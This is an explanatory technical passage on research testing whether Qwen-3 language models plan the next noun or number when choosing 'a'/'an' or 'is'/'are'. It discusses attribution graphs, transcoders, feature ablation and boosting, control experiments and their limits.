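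The models did worse in Spanish. Recall of "el" was generally high, though not perfect in any model. Recall of "la" improved with model size but never exceeded 0.6. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 is not very capable in languages other than English and Chinese. If they are right, the result is weak evidence about whether gender agreement is harder to prepare for than "a" and "an", and a model with stronger Spanish would be a better test.

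All of these models were instruction-tuned, meaning they were further trained to follow requests after learning to predict text. To see whether this mattered, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the two English tasks with the base versions, which lack that training, in sizes up to 14B. On the article task, the base models did slightly better, with higher recall of "an" from 1.7B upwards. So models don't need instruction tuning to choose "an" correctly.

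On the verb task, the instruction-tuned models did much better than the base models, and only they reached high recall of "is". The base models' prompts left out the request to repeat the sentence, but Hanna and Ameisen found that this made little difference. They attribute the contrast to training data, since the article prompts resemble ordinary text and the verb prompts involve arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and two tasks are too few to test it.

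### What models write after the wrong article or verb

A small model might write "a" before "accountant" because it cannot identify the occupation from its description. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen supplied the article or verb themselves, once in the correct form and once in the wrong one, and recorded what the model wrote next.

Given the correct article, models above 4B parameters wrote the expected noun more than 80% of the time, and smaller models had lower but moderate accuracy. Most of the models could therefore produce most of the nouns, at least with the article as a hint. Given the wrong article, the models were much less accurate, but the best ones still wrote the expected noun 30% to 40% of the time, producing phrases like "a accountant". This happened both with nouns that take "a" and with nouns that take "an".

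Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models may sometimes plan the noun so strongly that they write it even when it clashes with the article. But a model that improvises could also write "a accountant", because the description is still in the text and the model could work out the noun from it only on reaching that position. The result shows that the description strongly influences the noun, but it doesn't show when the model first represented the noun.

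The verb task shows more clearly that the smaller models can do the subtraction. With the correct verb, every model wrote the correct number every time. With the wrong verb, the smaller models still wrote the correct number always or almost always, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". The base models also wrote the correct number after the wrong verb, so poor arithmetic does not explain their low recall of "is" either.

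The 14B and 32B models, by contrast, wrote the correct number much less often after the wrong verb, and after "is" they tended to write "1" whatever the subtraction gave. Hanna and Ameisen are unsure why, but these models seem to change the number to fit the verb because they are more sensitive to agreement. Ablation experiments on the number, like those on the noun, therefore need the preceding word to be supplied by hand.

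Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the small models can do the task but fail to plan. At least two failures fit that description. A small model may not finish the subtraction until it has to write the number, one token after it produces the verb. Or it may already represent the number at "there" but lack the connection that would make "is" more likely. Both models would write "there are 1 dog", so distinguishing them requires checking which features are active before the verb.

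## Tracing the choice of article back to the planned word

An attribution graph maps how a model arrived at a single prediction. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the most likely next tokens. Each edge shows how strongly one node affects another. A graph for the accountant prompt can show whether an "accountant" feature is active at "is", and whether it pushes the model towards "an".

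*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed the method on Anthropic's own models. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) released free software for it, along with the Qwen-3 transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used. The transcoders only cover models up to 14 billion parameters, so there are no graphs for Qwen-3 32B.

### Turning one prediction into a sum of effects

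The method first replaces each MLP with its transcoder plus an error term. For an MLP with input $h$,

$$MLP(h) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the part of the MLP's true output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. With this correction, the substitute model gives exactly the same output as the original. This holds only for the prompt under study, because $\varepsilon$ is a fixed list of numbers calculated from that prompt.

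Attention and normalisation are also nonlinear. Attention gives each earlier position a weight that depends on the text, and normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before a layer uses it. The software records the attention weights and the divisors from the ordinary run and treats them as constants. The effect of one feature on the next then involves only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so the input to any feature splits exactly into contributions from earlier nodes.

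For two features at the same position, Dunefsky and colleagues give the contribution of source $s$ to target $t$ as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ is its decoder vector, and $e_t$ is the target's row of $W_{enc}$, which is the direction the target responds to. Apart from the normalisation constant, the dot product is the same for every prompt, and only the activation changes.

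Suppose an "accountant" feature has an activation of 4, and its decoder vector has a dot product of 0.5 with the input direction of a feature that promotes "an". The edge between them is then 2. If everything else contributes −0.5, the "an" feature has an activation of 1.5. We can use an edge to predict what an ablation will do. Here, removing "accountant" would lower the "an" feature's input by 2, to −0.5, and ReLU would turn that into zero.

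When the source is at an earlier position, its contribution has to pass through attention. Each attention head multiplies it by a recorded attention weight and a fixed matrix, and the edge is the sum of the contributions along all such routes. This is how "financial" can have an edge to a feature at "is".

For an output token, the target direction is the token's unembedding vector minus the average of all unembedding vectors. Subtracting the average removes any effect that raises every logit equally, since such an effect leaves the probabilities unchanged. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error term stops there, and the error term itself is left unexplained.

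The software traces backwards from the most likely next tokens, using enough of them to cover 95% of the probability, up to a limit of ten. Hanna and Ameisen then trace back from the most influential features, up to a limit of 7,500. This takes seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the 14B model. Their experiments can run on one graphics card with 40 GB of memory, although Hanna and Ameisen recommend three terabytes of disk space.

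### Ranking and pruning

A short prompt can still produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's influence on the output, including its influence through other nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to one. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, with a row for each target and a column for each source, then $A^2$ gives the strength of all two-step routes, $A^3$ that of all three-step routes, and so on. The total is

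$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The row of $B$ for "an" contains every node's influence on "an". If there are several likely outputs, the software averages their rows, weighted by probability.

A small graph with invented numbers illustrates this. "Article next" stands for features that signal that some article should follow, and "worked example" for the sentence that precedes each description in the article task.

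| Target | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| the output "an" | "say an" 0.4, "article next" 0.5, error 0.1 |
| "say an" | "accountant" 0.6, "article next" 0.2, error 0.2 |
| "article next" | worked example 0.9, error 0.1 |
| "accountant" | "financial records" 0.8, error 0.2 |

The influence of "accountant" on the output is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. "Article next" affects the output both directly and through "say an", so its influence is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.58. One step further back, "financial records" has an influence of 0.19 and the worked example has 0.52. Together, these parts of the prompt account for 0.71 of the influence, and error terms account for the remaining 0.29. Of the influence that starts in the prompt, 0.19/0.71, or 27%, passes through "accountant".

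Hanna and Ameisen prune the graph before displaying it. They keep the smallest set of nodes that accounts for 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its strength by its target's influence, and keep enough edges to account for 98%. With these settings, Ameisen and colleagues usually kept about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

They chose the pruning thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. On one of their prompts, raising the node threshold from 80% to 95% increased the number of nodes from 55 to 236. So if an "accountant" feature is missing from the pruned graph, an experimenter should check the full graph before concluding that the feature was inactive.

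In the last step, a researcher manually labels each remaining feature and groups those that seem to do the same job. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to group features automatically, but no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed.

### The graph for "accountant"

The prompt for this graph is "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is", and Qwen-3 14B continues with "an". In the version that Hanna and Ameisen labelled, the main route has four steps:

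1. The words about finance activate "accountant" features.
2. These activate features that promote the word or its beginning, such as one labelled "say 'acc'".
3. The word-promoting features activate "say 'an'" features.
4. The "say 'an'" features raise the logit of "an".

The connection to "say 'an'" in step 3 makes this a candidate for backward planning. A model that had only worked out the occupation early, the way a model might retrieve "Austin" at "Texas", could have the features in steps 1 and 2 without using them to choose the article.

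The graph covers only the choice of article, however. It doesn't show whether the same features later help the model write "accountant", which forward planning requires. To find out, an experimenter would have to add "an" to the prompt and trace the next prediction, or intervene on the features. The word-promoting features already raise the logit of "accountant" at "is", but the noun needs an article before it, and the features that call for one presumably have a stronger effect there.

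Hanna and Ameisen note that the "accountant" features appear to represent the word wherever it comes up, not only when the model is planning to use it, and Lindsey and colleagues had found the same in Claude 3.5 Haiku. So such a feature can be identified as a planning feature only by when it activates and how it affects the article, not by which texts activate it.

This makes it harder to tell a planned word from a topic. Hanna and Ameisen call the feature "accountant" in some places and "accounting" in another. An accounting feature might be active for any description of financial work, including descriptions of a bookkeeper or a bank teller, which take "a". An experimenter could trace several financial occupations and compare the graphs. If the same features push towards "an" in all of them, the features represent the topic, and the model learned to associate it with "an" from text about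 money. If the features are much stronger for "accountant" than for "teller", the word is a better label than the topic.

### An automatic rule for finding planning features

Labelling graphs by hand is too slow for hundreds of prompts, so Hanna and Ameisen inspected only some of them and wrote a rule for the rest. A feature counts as a planning feature if it is active at the last token of the prompt and meets at least one of two conditions:

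- it promotes the planned word or a prefix of it;
- the planned word occurs in at least five of the ten texts that activate it most strongly.

They report that the rule finds features similar to those they found by hand, but it can also select features unrelated to planning. Texts about accounting often contain "accountant", so a topic feature can easily meet the second condition. The rule also doesn't depend on edges, so it can select a feature that has no effect on the article.

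Another problem is that the prefix condition is too broad. It is meant for features like "say 'acc'", since a model may write a long word in several tokens, but it also covers a feature that promotes "an" when the planned word is "anchor" or "analyst", because those words start with "an". Ablating such a feature would make "an" less likely even if the model had planned nothing. This can't happen with nouns that take "a", so it could create a false difference between the two articles. Few nouns start with "an", and the agreement with the manual search suggests that the problem is small, but anyone repeating the experiment should exclude "a" and "an" from the list of prefixes.

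The rule can also miss planning features. It checks only for the noun in the answer key, so if the model is about to write "auditor", the rule finds no plan for "accountant", even though the model may have planned "auditor". Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that models don't always plan the expected noun, and that in some cases they found no node for it. One remedy is to supply the article, let the model write its noun, and apply the rule to that noun. The rule also ignores features at earlier positions. If an "accountant" feature is active only at "records", attention could still carry its effect to "is".

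### How much influence passes through planning features

For each prompt, Hanna and Ameisen calculated how much of the flow from the prompt to the output passes through planning features. They did this separately for "a" and "an" items and for correct and incorrect predictions.

On "an" items, the share tended to be larger when the model chose the right article. On "a" items, it was larger when the model was wrong, though the difference was smaller. There were about as many planning features for "a" items as for "an" items, so their number doesn't explain the contrast. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning features are not generally helpful for producing "a". A model that represents "bookkeeper" may not need that representation to produce "a", because "a" is already its default.

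The share was not large for either article. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the flow passes through features that activate when an article is needed and promote both "a" and "an". In the invented graph above, "article next" has more than twice the influence of "accountant", but it may not affect the choice between "a" and "an".

According to Hanna and colleagues, the software can also trace back from the difference between two logits. This removes most of the common part. Suppose that, in the invented graph, "article next" affects "a" and "an" equally and the other sources don't affect "a". Tracing from the difference between "an" and "a" then removes the direct edge from "article next", and the share passing through "accountant" rises from 27% to 73%, although the model hasn't changed. The second figure would be more useful for the article task.

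The shares have two other limitations. Ameisen and colleagues' calculation uses absolute values, so a feature that makes "an" less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely. The prompts that a model gets right may also have clearer descriptions than those it gets wrong. A clear description could lead to both stronger noun features and the right article, without the features affecting the article. Only an intervention can separate these possibilities, and when Hanna and Ameisen ablated planning features, "an" became less likely.

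### What the mid-sized models lack

Qwen-3 4B and 8B produce "an" on only some of the items that require it. Hanna and Ameisen call the models' circuits "nascent" and consider two possible reasons for the inconsistency. The planning features may be missing or too weakly active, or they may be active but lack connections to the features that promote the article. To test the first explanation, Hanna and Ameisen counted the active planning features on items that require "an".

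| Qwen-3 model | When it writes "an" | When it wrongly writes "a" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | never happens | very few |
| 4B and 8B | many | notably fewer |
| 14B | many | slightly fewer |

The mid-sized models seem to fail at least partly because they activate too few planning features. When they do activate them, they often choose the right article, so the features probably have some working connection to "an". Hanna and Ameisen did not test the connections separately in this analysis, so weak connections could also contribute to the failures.

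The counts also suggest why the two smallest models always write "a". They can often produce the noun once they have the article, but they have hardly any features for the noun at "is". This is consistent with these models computing the noun only when they have to write it.

Vague descriptions are a less interesting possible explanation for the gap in the 4B and 8B models. If the description leaves the noun uncertain, a model may activate fewer "accountant" features and also be right to prefer "a". The same pattern would appear if the model was planning a different noun, because the rule only covers features for the expected noun. Repeating the count on items where the model gives the expected noun a high probability after "an" would show whether the gap persists.

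Comparing raw counts of planning features between model sizes is riskier than comparing right and wrong answers within one model. Each layer has its own transcoder, so a representation that persists through ten layers can appear as ten features. On a prompt about Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. Larger models usually have more layers, so they can have more planning features without planning more.

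### Graphs for verbs and Spanish articles

The verb task produced similar graphs. When one animal is left, features for "1" activate features that promote "is", just as the "accountant" features lead to "an". Planning features were more common for the numbers 1 to 3 than for larger numbers, and "is" items had more of them than any group of "are" items.

Hanna and Ameisen are not sure why. The models may have special representations of small numbers because these are so frequent, or the transcoders may have missed the features for larger numbers. A feature for "6" is also less useful, since "are" doesn't depend on the exact number. The selection rule could also contribute. The digit "1" appears in dates, lists and prices, so it is much more likely than "accountant" to turn up by chance in five of a feature's ten top texts.

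More influence passed through planning features on the "is" items that models got right than on those they got wrong. This is weaker evidence than the corresponding result for "an" because only the 4B model had a real mixture of right and wrong answers on "is", so the comparison is largely between different models.

The Spanish task had far fewer planning features than the English article task, although the prompts had nearly the same format. Some of the features Hanna and Ameisen found fire on the English word, so a prompt describing an octopus might activate a feature for "octopus" rather than "pulpo". They therefore counted features in either language. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so a feature for an English word would need a further link to the Spanish article. That link could exist if the feature represents the concept in both languages, but Qwen-3 had too few planning features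 to test this properly. Hanna and Ameisen again suspect that the models' limited Spanish is the cause.

### What the graphs leave out

Error terms can hide part of the route from the prompt to the output. Ameisen and colleagues calculate a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that they can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens. The score is 71% in the invented graph. For one real prompt in a small 18-layer research model, it was 37% with one transcoder per layer and 61% with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can write to all later layers. The per-layer transcoders accounted for almost as much of the input to individual nodes as the cross-layer transcoder did, but small losses at each step add up over a long route.

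The Qwen-3 transcoders are single-layer, and Hanna and Ameisen report no reconstruction error for them. Anyone using them should calculate the replacement score for each graph and be wary of graphs where most of the influence comes from error terms. Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths through the graph, but Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for a model with nine billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. They can also misrepresent the model. In the Copenhagen example, the cross-layer version merges a chain of steps that the original model may carry out separately.

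A transcoder may also have no feature for a word, or may split it across several narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. A graph for one prompt can therefore miss part of a plan, and graphs for different prompts may show different features for the same word. Grouping related features helps when a word is split across them, but it can't recover a feature that the transcoder never learned.

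Hanna and Ameisen checked for such missing features in their ten Chinese sentences with measure words. The graphs contained planning features for nouns such as "bird" and "painting", but often no feature that promoted the particular measure word. They suppressed the planning features of one sentence, boosted those of another, and counted how often the model switched to the other sentence's measure word. The most successful model switched in 52.2% of cases, which would be 47 of the 90 possible pairs. When they repeated the test with all other features held fixed (a direct-effects intervention), the effect was about half as large. Later MLPs must have carried some of the effect, so they probably contain relevant features even where the graph shows none.

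A more basic gap is that the graph doesn't explain attention. It records what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Their graph shows that the model writes "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier, but not that the model found it by looking for what had followed "Aunt" before.

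Something similar could happen in the article task, because every prompt contains a worked example. A model might attend to "is a biologist" to predict that an article comes next, and the graph would show only an edge from that sentence. This probably matters less for the question of planning, which concerns what happens once information about the noun has reached "is". For tasks that depend more on attention, Hanna and colleagues point to work by Kamath and colleagues (2025) that extends the graphs to cover attention.

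The graphs also contain only active features. If "accountant" works partly by turning off a feature that promotes "a", the graph will not show that feature. Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of prompts and looking for features that are active in only one. The "accountant" and "teller" prompts would be a suitable pair here.

Feature labels remain the least certain part. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous labelling mistakes even with addition, where they could check a feature against every possible sum. They thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. In the accountant graph, a feature for articles in general could similarly be mislabelled as "say 'an'". Comparing how strongly the feature promotes "a" and "an" is a quick check, and having two people label the same graph separately would show how much the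 labels depend on judgement.

### How far to trust a graph

A graph describes the substitute model, which could reach the same output as the original through different steps. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this on 20 prompts by ablating each feature in the graph and measuring the effect on later features in the original model. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.72, so strong connections in the graph usually corresponded to strong effects.

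They also disturbed the substitute and the original in the same way and compared the results. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The directions agreed less after further layers, and the sizes of the changes diverged even more. A short connection is therefore more trustworthy than a route through many layers. These measurements come from a small Anthropic model, so they are only a rough guide to Qwen-3.

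There is also some evidence from open models. Hanna and colleagues traced how Gemma-2 2B completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they suppressed these and boosted features for California, the most likely answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This took strong interventions, with multipliers of −4 and 10. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have worked together to replicate and extend the method.

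Another option is to trace circuits using neurons alone, without transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen cite Arora and colleagues (2025), whose work suggests that this may be possible. It would avoid the transcoder's reconstruction errors and make it easier to compare model families, since few models have transcoders. But neurons are polysemantic, and transcoder features clearly outperformed them in tests by Ameisen and colleagues. The researchers still expect neuron graphs to yield useful findings.

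Some of a graph's predictions are barely worth testing, whichever units it uses. With attention held fixed, ablating a feature almost has to change the features it feeds directly, because the edges between them were calculated from the same weights. Ameisen and colleagues therefore regard the effects further along the graph as the real test. In the accountant graph, ablating "accountant" would almost automatically reduce "say 'acc'". A drop in "say 'an'" and in the probability of "an" would be much better evidence that the route is real.

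## Ablating and boosting the planned-word features

According to the graph for the accountant prompt, silencing the "accountant" features should make "an" less likely. Hanna and Ameisen tested this prediction on their article, verb and Spanish tasks. They also tested whether strengthening the planned-word features makes the correct article or verb more likely.

### The procedure for one item

An experimenter takes each prompt through five steps:

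1. Run the model and record the probability of the correct article after "is".
2. Use the automatic rule to select the planning features active at "is". For the accountant prompt, these include "accountant" and "say 'acc'" features.
3. In each layer's list of feature activations $z$, change only the entries for the selected features, to zero for ablation or to five times their usual values for boosting. This gives $z'$.
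4. Run the model again, adding $W_{dec}(z' - z)$ to the output of each MLP that has a selected feature.
5. Record the new probability of the correct article.

Later layers respond to the edit as they would to any other change in the residual stream. If the "accountant" feature normally activates a "say 'an'" feature, ablating "accountant" also weakens the "say 'an'" feature, and the new probability includes that effect. The rule doesn't normally select the "say 'an'" features themselves.

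If the selected features are in several layers, the experimenter should recompute $z$ at each layer during the second run. For example, the "say 'acc'" feature might normally have an activation of 3 but fall to 1 once "accountant" is ablated. Subtracting 1 then turns it off, whereas subtracting the original 3 would push the model away from "acc".

In an invented example, "an" leads "a" by one logit on one item, and the planning features contribute two logits to that lead. Ablating them puts "a" ahead by one, so the probability of "an" falls from 73% to 27%. On another item, "a" leads by three logits, and the planning features contribute only half a logit to "an". Boosting adds four times that contribution, or two logits, and "an" rises from 5% to 27%. Real models won't respond this proportionally, but boosting a feature always changes it four times as much as ablating it does, so the two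 effects aren't directly comparable.

Recording the probabilities of both "a" and "an" also helps explain why "an" became less likely. Either "a" has gained probability, or the model has become unlikely to write either article, and only the first is evidence about planning.

Hanna and Ameisen measured the ablation's effect on the article ("a" or "an"), so this experiment tests backward planning. Testing forward planning on the same items would require another run, with the ablation still in place and "an" inserted manually.

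### Why they ablate successes and boost failures

Hanna and Ameisen ablated planning features on items where the model predicted the right article, and boosted them where it predicted the wrong one. This leaves room for ablation to lower the right article's probability and for boosting to raise it. Ablation can hardly lower the probability of "an" if it is already 2%, and boosting can hardly raise it if it is already 98%.

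But choosing items by their outcome can itself create an apparent effect. In some successes, "an" is only just ahead of "a", so almost any disturbance could reverse the result. Narrow failures can turn into successes in the same way. Even irrelevant features might therefore seem to do some harm when ablated and some good when boosted. Ruling this out requires a control with random features.

The choice also means the two interventions cover different items and partly different models. The 0.6B and 1.7B models never write "an", so they have no "an" successes on which to ablate features. The 14B model has a recall above 0.8 for "an", so its boosting result comes from fewer than 21 of the 105 "an" items. Failures on "a" items are rare in every model.

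The failures may differ from the successes in other ways too. A model that writes "a" for the accountant prompt may have been planning "bookkeeper". In that case, boosting "accountant" strengthens a different noun from the one the model was going to write. If "an" becomes more likely, the features can influence the article, but this doesn't show that they influenced it much before the boost.

A fuller study would ablate and boost the planned-word features on every item, and report successes and failures separately. This would take little compute, since each intervention is one more run of the model on a short prompt.

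### Results for articles and verbs

When the correct article was "an", ablating the planning features made it less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely. The improvement from boosting was slightly larger in larger models. When the correct article was "a", neither intervention had much effect.

Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models. Counting the active planning features in these models had not shown whether those features had a working connection to "an". The boosting result suggests that they do, even on items the models get wrong. The connection could still be weak, because multiplying a feature by five can make a weak connection visible.

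The verb task gave similar results. Ablation generally made the correct verb less likely and boosting made it more likely, but only on "is" items. The two interventions were again tested on different sets of models, because models from 8B upwards make no mistakes on "is" and boosting could only be tried on the smaller ones. No model fails on "are", so boosting could not be tried on those items.

In Spanish, neither intervention had much effect. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this mainly to the small number of planning features on these items. If the rule selects no features on an item, $z'$ equals $z$ and the intervention changes nothing. The Spanish result is therefore weak evidence about whether Qwen-3 plans "pulpo".

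### Why "a" hardly responds

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning features matter more when a model has to go against its prior expectations. Ablating the "accountant" features removes a reason to write "an" instead of the default, "a", whereas ablating the "bookkeeper" features leaves that default in place.

Both articles have about the same number of planning features, so the number of features doesn't explain the difference on the article task. It might explain the difference on the verb task, because "is" items have more planning features to ablate. The article task is therefore better evidence for the default explanation.

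Another possible cause is the way softmax turns logits into probabilities. Suppose "a" leads by four logits on one item and "an" leads by half a logit on another. If ablation reduces each lead by one logit, "a" falls from 98% to 95%, while "an" falls from 62% to 38%. The logits changed by the same amount in both cases, but the second drop in probability is about eight times as large. Reporting the logit difference alongside the probabilities would make this visible.

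This can't be the whole explanation, because boosting also had almost no effect on "a" items where the model had failed to write "a", and those had room for improvement. This suggests that features for nouns like "bookkeeper" do little to promote "a", but the evidence is weak because the model failed on so few "a" items.

### How large a drop to expect

The invented noun probabilities for the accountant prompt show roughly what an ablation should do. They were 0.55 for "accountant", 0.15 for "auditor", 0.20 for "bookkeeper" and 0.10 for "clerk", so the probability of "an" is 0.70. Suppose an ablation removes one noun completely and the others share its probability in proportion to their own.

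| Noun removed | Probability of "an" afterwards |
|---|---|
| none | 0.70 |
| accountant | 0.33 |
| auditor | 0.65 |
| bookkeeper | 0.88 |
| accountant and auditor | 0 |

Without "accountant", the model would switch to "a".

The size of the drop depends on the nouns that remain. Let $p$ be the probability of the planned noun, and let $s$ be the share of the remaining probability that belongs to nouns with the same article. The correct article has a probability of $p + (1-p)s$ before the ablation and $s$ after it, so

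$$\text{drop} = p\,(1 - s)$$

For "accountant", this is 0.55 × 0.67, or 0.37. If most of the alternatives take the same article, $s$ is close to one and the article hardly changes. In an invented example, the description "An institution that awards degrees is" has probabilities of 0.60 for "university", 0.35 for "college" and 0.05 for "academy". Removing "university" lowers the probability of "a" only from 0.95 to 0.88. The ablation would seem to fail even if the model had planned "university" and used it to choose "a". An unchanged article is therefore weak evidence against planning unless the alternatives take the other article.

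The same formula gives another reason to expect larger effects on "an" items, because 77% of the nouns in the article dataset take "a". If the alternatives to the planned noun follow this ratio and $p$ is 0.55, the expected drop is 0.42 for an "an" item and 0.13 for an "a" item. A model with no built-in preference for "a" would therefore still show a threefold difference. Hanna and Ameisen describe the effects on "a" items as almost zero, which is less than this calculation predicts. The default explanation therefore probably still accounts for some of the asymmetry, but part of it may just reflect that most of the available nouns take "a".

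An experimenter can calculate the expected drop for each item before ablating anything. They supply "an" and record the probabilities of the nouns that follow, do the same with "a", and then multiply each noun's probability by that of its article. This gives a table like the invented one, but for the real model. If the expected drop is large and the ablation produces none, that is good evidence that the features don't influence the article. If almost no drop is expected, the item provides little evidence either way.

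An ablation may remove more or less than one noun. "Accountant" features that respond to accounting in general may also support "auditor", and ablating them could remove both. The features may also be only part of the model's representation of "accountant", in which case the noun keeps some of its probability. Comparing the nouns' probabilities before and after the ablation shows which happened.

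### The random-feature control

To check that their results weren't due to chance, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with random features. For an item with $n$ planning features, they ablated or boosted $n$ other features active at the last position.

Boosting random features did not improve performance on either English task, so the boosting result probably doesn't come only from choosing items the model got wrong. The ablation results are a little less clear, because Hanna and Ameisen write in the main text that ablating random features occasionally harms performance, but in the appendix they call both random interventions ineffective.

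The main weakness of this control is that it matches only the number of features. Hanna and Ameisen don't say that the random features were as active as the planning features or influenced the output as much. The random features probably had less influence. When Ameisen and colleagues pruned their graphs, about a tenth of the nodes usually accounted for 80% of the influence, so a random draw will mostly pick features that do very little. The planning features might have a larger effect simply because they are stronger.

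A stricter control would use features from the same layers, matched on their total influence in the attribution graph. Comparing the length of the vector $W_{dec}(z' - z)$ in the two conditions would also help, since a larger change to the residual stream can do more damage whatever it represents. Features for "financial" or "records" would be particularly useful for comparison because they are active on the prompt and belong to the same topic as "accountant", but don't stand for a noun that takes "an". Since they also help to activate the "accountant" features, the experimenter would have to hold the "accountant" features at their original values while ablating the "financial" or "records" features.

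### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can put a model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is common. They tested three widely used methods, including reconstruction with sparse autoencoders, and all three produced activations that differed from natural ones.

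Grant and colleagues call such a difference harmless if it doesn't affect the computation in question, for instance because later layers don't use that direction, and pernicious if it activates pathways that the model doesn't normally use. In the pernicious case, the output may match the experimenter's prediction for the wrong reason. In the article task, a strong boost to "accountant" could activate an unrelated feature that promotes "an".

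Boosting carries more of this risk than ablation. A transcoder feature is inactive on most text, so zero is a normal value for it, but five times its usual activation may be higher than it ever gets. Grant and colleagues suggest this may have happened in experiments by Lindsey and colleagues, which multiplied features by up to 15.

Even when zero is a normal value for a feature, it can be unusual in combination with the values of the other features. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with natural activations that fill a circle of radius $r$. If an experimenter takes the first coordinate from one natural point and the second from another, the new point can be as far as $1.41r$ from the centre, although both coordinates are normal. Similarly, a model's "accountant" features may never naturally be zero while its features for financial records are fully active.

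Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a scale for judging how far an intervention goes. They compare two prompts that differ in one respect. If a unit has activation $a$ on the first prompt and $a'$ on the second, setting it to a value $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the unit unchanged, −1 gives it the value from the other prompt, and 0 sets it halfway between the two. Doses between −1 and +1 keep the unit within the range that the two prompts produce naturally.

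Suppose an "accountant" feature has an activation of 4 on the accountant prompt. On the "teller" prompt, it should be inactive if it represents the word "accountant", but it might have an activation of 3 if it represents accounting in general.

| Intervention | Dose if silent on "teller" | Dose if 3 on "teller" |
|---|---|---|
| none (activation 4) | +1 | +1 |
| ablation (activation 0) | −1 | −7 |
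| fivefold boost (activation 20) | +9 | +33 |

Ablating a feature that is specific to the word is reasonable because it gives the feature the value it would have had on the other prompt. Ablating a topic feature changes its value by far more than the difference between the two prompts. The fivefold boost is extreme for both kinds of feature. Ahmad and colleagues studied neurons and similar units rather than transcoder features, and found that effects were roughly proportional to the dose between −1 and +1 but levelled off beyond −1.

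As a remedy, they suggest varying the feature's activation within its natural range. In this example, an experimenter could set the feature to 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 and plot the difference between the logits of "an" and "a" at each value. A steady decline would be better evidence than a single comparison. For boosting, the experimenter could try multipliers of 1.5, 2 and 3 before 5, and note the highest activation the feature reaches on ordinary text.

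Resample ablation instead replaces a feature's activation with values it takes elsewhere. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes two versions. The first draws from all of the feature's activations. The second draws only from the nonzero ones, and replaces the activation only where the feature is already active. For a feature as rare as "accountant", the first version would nearly always draw a zero, making it almost the same as ordinary ablation. The second would change the feature's strength but never switch it off.

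*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) lists other methods, including optimal ablation, which chooses the replacement value that distorts the model least. It also cites work by Luo and colleagues, who trained a second model on natural activations and used it to return steered activations to the normal range.

Software can also flag suspicious runs. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models (models that score the answers of other models), records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of a component's activations on ordinary inputs. It then measures how far an altered activation $a$ is from them:

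$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a - \mu)}$$

By default, the library flags any activation with $D$ above 2. It labels a flagged activation pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in the output, and harmless otherwise. But for normally distributed vectors with 1,000 entries, a typical $D$ is about 32 even without intervention, so the cut-off for $D$ should come from a separate set of ordinary prompts. A real planning feature should also have a large effect, so a large effect doesn't make an intervention misleading. It is more informative to check whether the "say 'an'" features respond as the graph predicts.

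### Later layers that compensate

Removing one part of a model can change what later parts do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This effect, called self-repair, can make an ablated component look less important than it is.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much later parts of a model compensate when an individual attention head is ablated. They compared the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token with the drop in that logit after ablation. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers across several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model overcorrected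 and gave the correct token a higher logit than before ablation.

They estimate that possibly 30% of the effect comes from the final normalisation. Ablation often makes the residual stream smaller, so dividing by its size leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, and the ablation removes 0.5 and increases the scale by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 rather than 0.5.

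The article test can mostly avoid this problem by using the difference between the logits of "an" and "a". A 2% increase in scale changes a difference of 1 to only 1.02, and final normalisation can't change which article has the higher logit.

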